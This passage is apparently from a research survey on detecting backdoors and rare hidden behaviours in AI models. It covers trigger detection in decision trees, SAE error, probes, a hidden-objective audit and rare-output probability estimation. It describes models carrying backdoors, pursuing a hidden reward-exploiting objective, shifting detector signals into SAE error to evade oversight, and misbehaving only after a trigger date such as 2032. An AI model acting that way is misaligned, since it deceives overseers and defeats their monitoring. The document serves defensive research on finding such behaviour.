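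Decision trees fall between these extremes. They apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until they reach a leaf. When all inputs are equally likely, checking for a trigger takes no longer than running the tree once. Suppose the original and altered trees each have 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in $10^{12}$. In the original tree, a random trigger has at least a 99 per cent chance of landing in a leaf that at least one input in 100,000 reaches. The trees give different answers wherever this leaf overlaps with the trigger's leaf in the altered tree, so the overlap contains at most one input in $10^{12}$. This is possible only if at most one input in ten million reaches the altered tree's leaf. Ordinary inputs land in such a rare leaf less than once in 10,000 times, so the defender can flag any input that does.

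This defence uses the structure of the tree and does not require the original's answer. An analyst might do something similar with a neural network by checking whether an output depends on a part of the leftover that is almost never active, but nobody has proved that this works. The assumption of a random trigger also favours the defender, since a real attacker could choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues needed this assumption because an attacker who controls the trigger can make the altered function look like an original and the original look altered.

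### Would training hide anything by itself?

All of these proofs involve a designer who wants to hide something, but in ordinary training nobody is trying to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever reduces the loss, and there is no obvious reason for a useful mechanism to end up where it looks like noise. Cryptographic hiding seems especially unlikely to arise by accident, because many parts have to fit together before it works, and a half-finished version would not reduce the loss.

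This is a good reason to doubt that training produces backdoors that no efficient program could detect. It is weaker evidence that current tools catch everything training puts in the leftover. A situation that comes up once in a million tokens occurs a million times in a trillion tokens of training text, often enough for a network to learn a response to it. The image classifiers that Staats and colleagues trained stored memorised wrong labels in random-looking directions, though nobody designed them to.

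Developers could also unintentionally reward a model for hiding bad behaviour. Suppose they train it to lower the score of a detector that reads only SAE features. The model could lower the score by behaving better or by moving the signal into the SAE error, and the training would reward both.

ARC's no-coincidence principle would support a more general reply. According to this principle, a circuit's structure explains any extremely unlikely property the circuit has. In 2025 ARC stated a precise version for reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input, with $3n$ bits of input and $3n$ bits of output. A circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in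 ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does would be about $e^{-1024}$.

The conjecture is that an efficient program can accept a short explanation for every circuit with the property, while rejecting every explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. Since the program may wrongly accept explanations for the rest, the explanations can be weaker than proofs.

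ARC proposed this as a conjecture. Refuting it outright would be very hard, because a refutation would also prove that P does not equal NP, which nobody has done. If P did equal NP, an efficient program could check the property directly, and the conjecture would be true. Dunbar and Aaronson later suggested replacing the random circuits with wide random neural networks, because the networks' outputs are nearly independent for suitable activation functions.

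Even if the conjecture is true, a designer with a secret key could hide the explanation from analysts. The principle also doesn't cover behaviour that isn't surprising. A model that chose among 50,000 tokens at random would produce any particular harmful word about once in 50,000 tries, so an occasional harmful word may have no special cause. But if a model carried out a coherent plan only under certain conditions, that behaviour would need a special cause.

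### What probes and audits have found

In a March 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether SAEs lose safety-relevant information. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on the kinds of requests it was trained on but clearly worse on new kinds.

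They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which let it use every latent. This probe, too, did worse on unfamiliar requests than the one trained on the full activations, so some information about harmful intent was in the SAE error. That information was easy to detect with a linear probe, but the researchers had to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

Audits test the harder case, in which investigators don't know what they are looking for. Anthropic ran one in 2025 on a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had access to the model's weights and training data, and SAE features were among the tools that helped them. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

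The SAE features therefore contained traces of the objective, but such traces can be enough to raise suspicion even if most of the mechanism lies in the leftover. To measure how much lies there, researchers would still need to remove the SAE error and check whether the planted behaviour survives. Anthropic's model was also not designed to evade SAEs in particular, so the audit provides little evidence about models that are.

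### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Researchers can also try to measure how often a behaviour occurs without first locating it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this *low probability estimation*. They tried to estimate how often language models with one, two and four layers would rank a chosen token first, using eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words in random order.

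The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. They tested 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use as much compute as 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always miss the token and estimate its probability as zero.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

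$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $t$ is the chosen token. Suppose the token has a probability of one in a million, and $q$ makes every input that produces it 10,000 times more common. A thousand samples will then contain about ten successes. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a success, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. One of the two methods changes each input token's probability separately, while the other can also favour combinations of tokens.

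The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or outputs on ordinary inputs. The better one, called quadratic logit decomposition, splits the last activation before the logits into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations give more than four billion artificial ones, enough to include very rare outputs. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit.

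The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The method using a normal distribution barely beat guessing the same number for every token, a baseline Wu and Hilton treat as equivalent to plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that changes each token separately worked better in the smaller models, and the one that allows for combinations worked better in the larger ones.

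This ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton score errors. Their measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no input that produced them. This is an especially serious mistake when checking a model for dangerous behaviour, because rare behaviour would be treated as impossible.

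They also introduced a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It estimates the chance that an activation gets part of the way there, then the chance that such an activation gets further, and multiplies the results. For example, six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

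Importance sampling also works on somewhat larger models for estimating how often one request leads to a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a version of each model that they had made less safe, then corrected for the difference. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would have, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording sometimes shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

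*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how often users will send especially risky queries when a small test set contains none. The forecasts were accurate when the researchers extrapolated from the most extreme test results, but fitting a standard distribution to all the results led to severe underestimates.

All of these methods still run the model on samples. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues instead used cumulant propagation to estimate the probabilities of rare events from the weights alone, though only in random, untrained networks. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of about two in a million. Their method still beat every alternative they tried at probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

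Wu and colleagues hope to eventually train models on estimates computed from the weights. Ordinary training cannot correct a catastrophic mistake that never occurs in the training samples, but these estimates could account for it.

Estimating the probability of a behaviour from a model's internals might also work when nobody can find an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output would take far too long, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

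Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake news articles from that year, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising details the testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that a few articles are convincing. An estimator that reads the weights might then detect that the model misbehaves whenever three particular neurons are active together, even if no test has activated all three.

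The Alignment Research Center considers a similar case in which three independent conditions each hold for one input in a million, so all three hold for one in $10^{18}$. Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to measure this, but an analyst who knows about the three conditions can measure each one separately with about three million runs in total. The estimate applies only to the inputs used to make it. Signs that the year is 2032, for example, will rarely occur together in randomised articles but will all be present when 2032 arrives.
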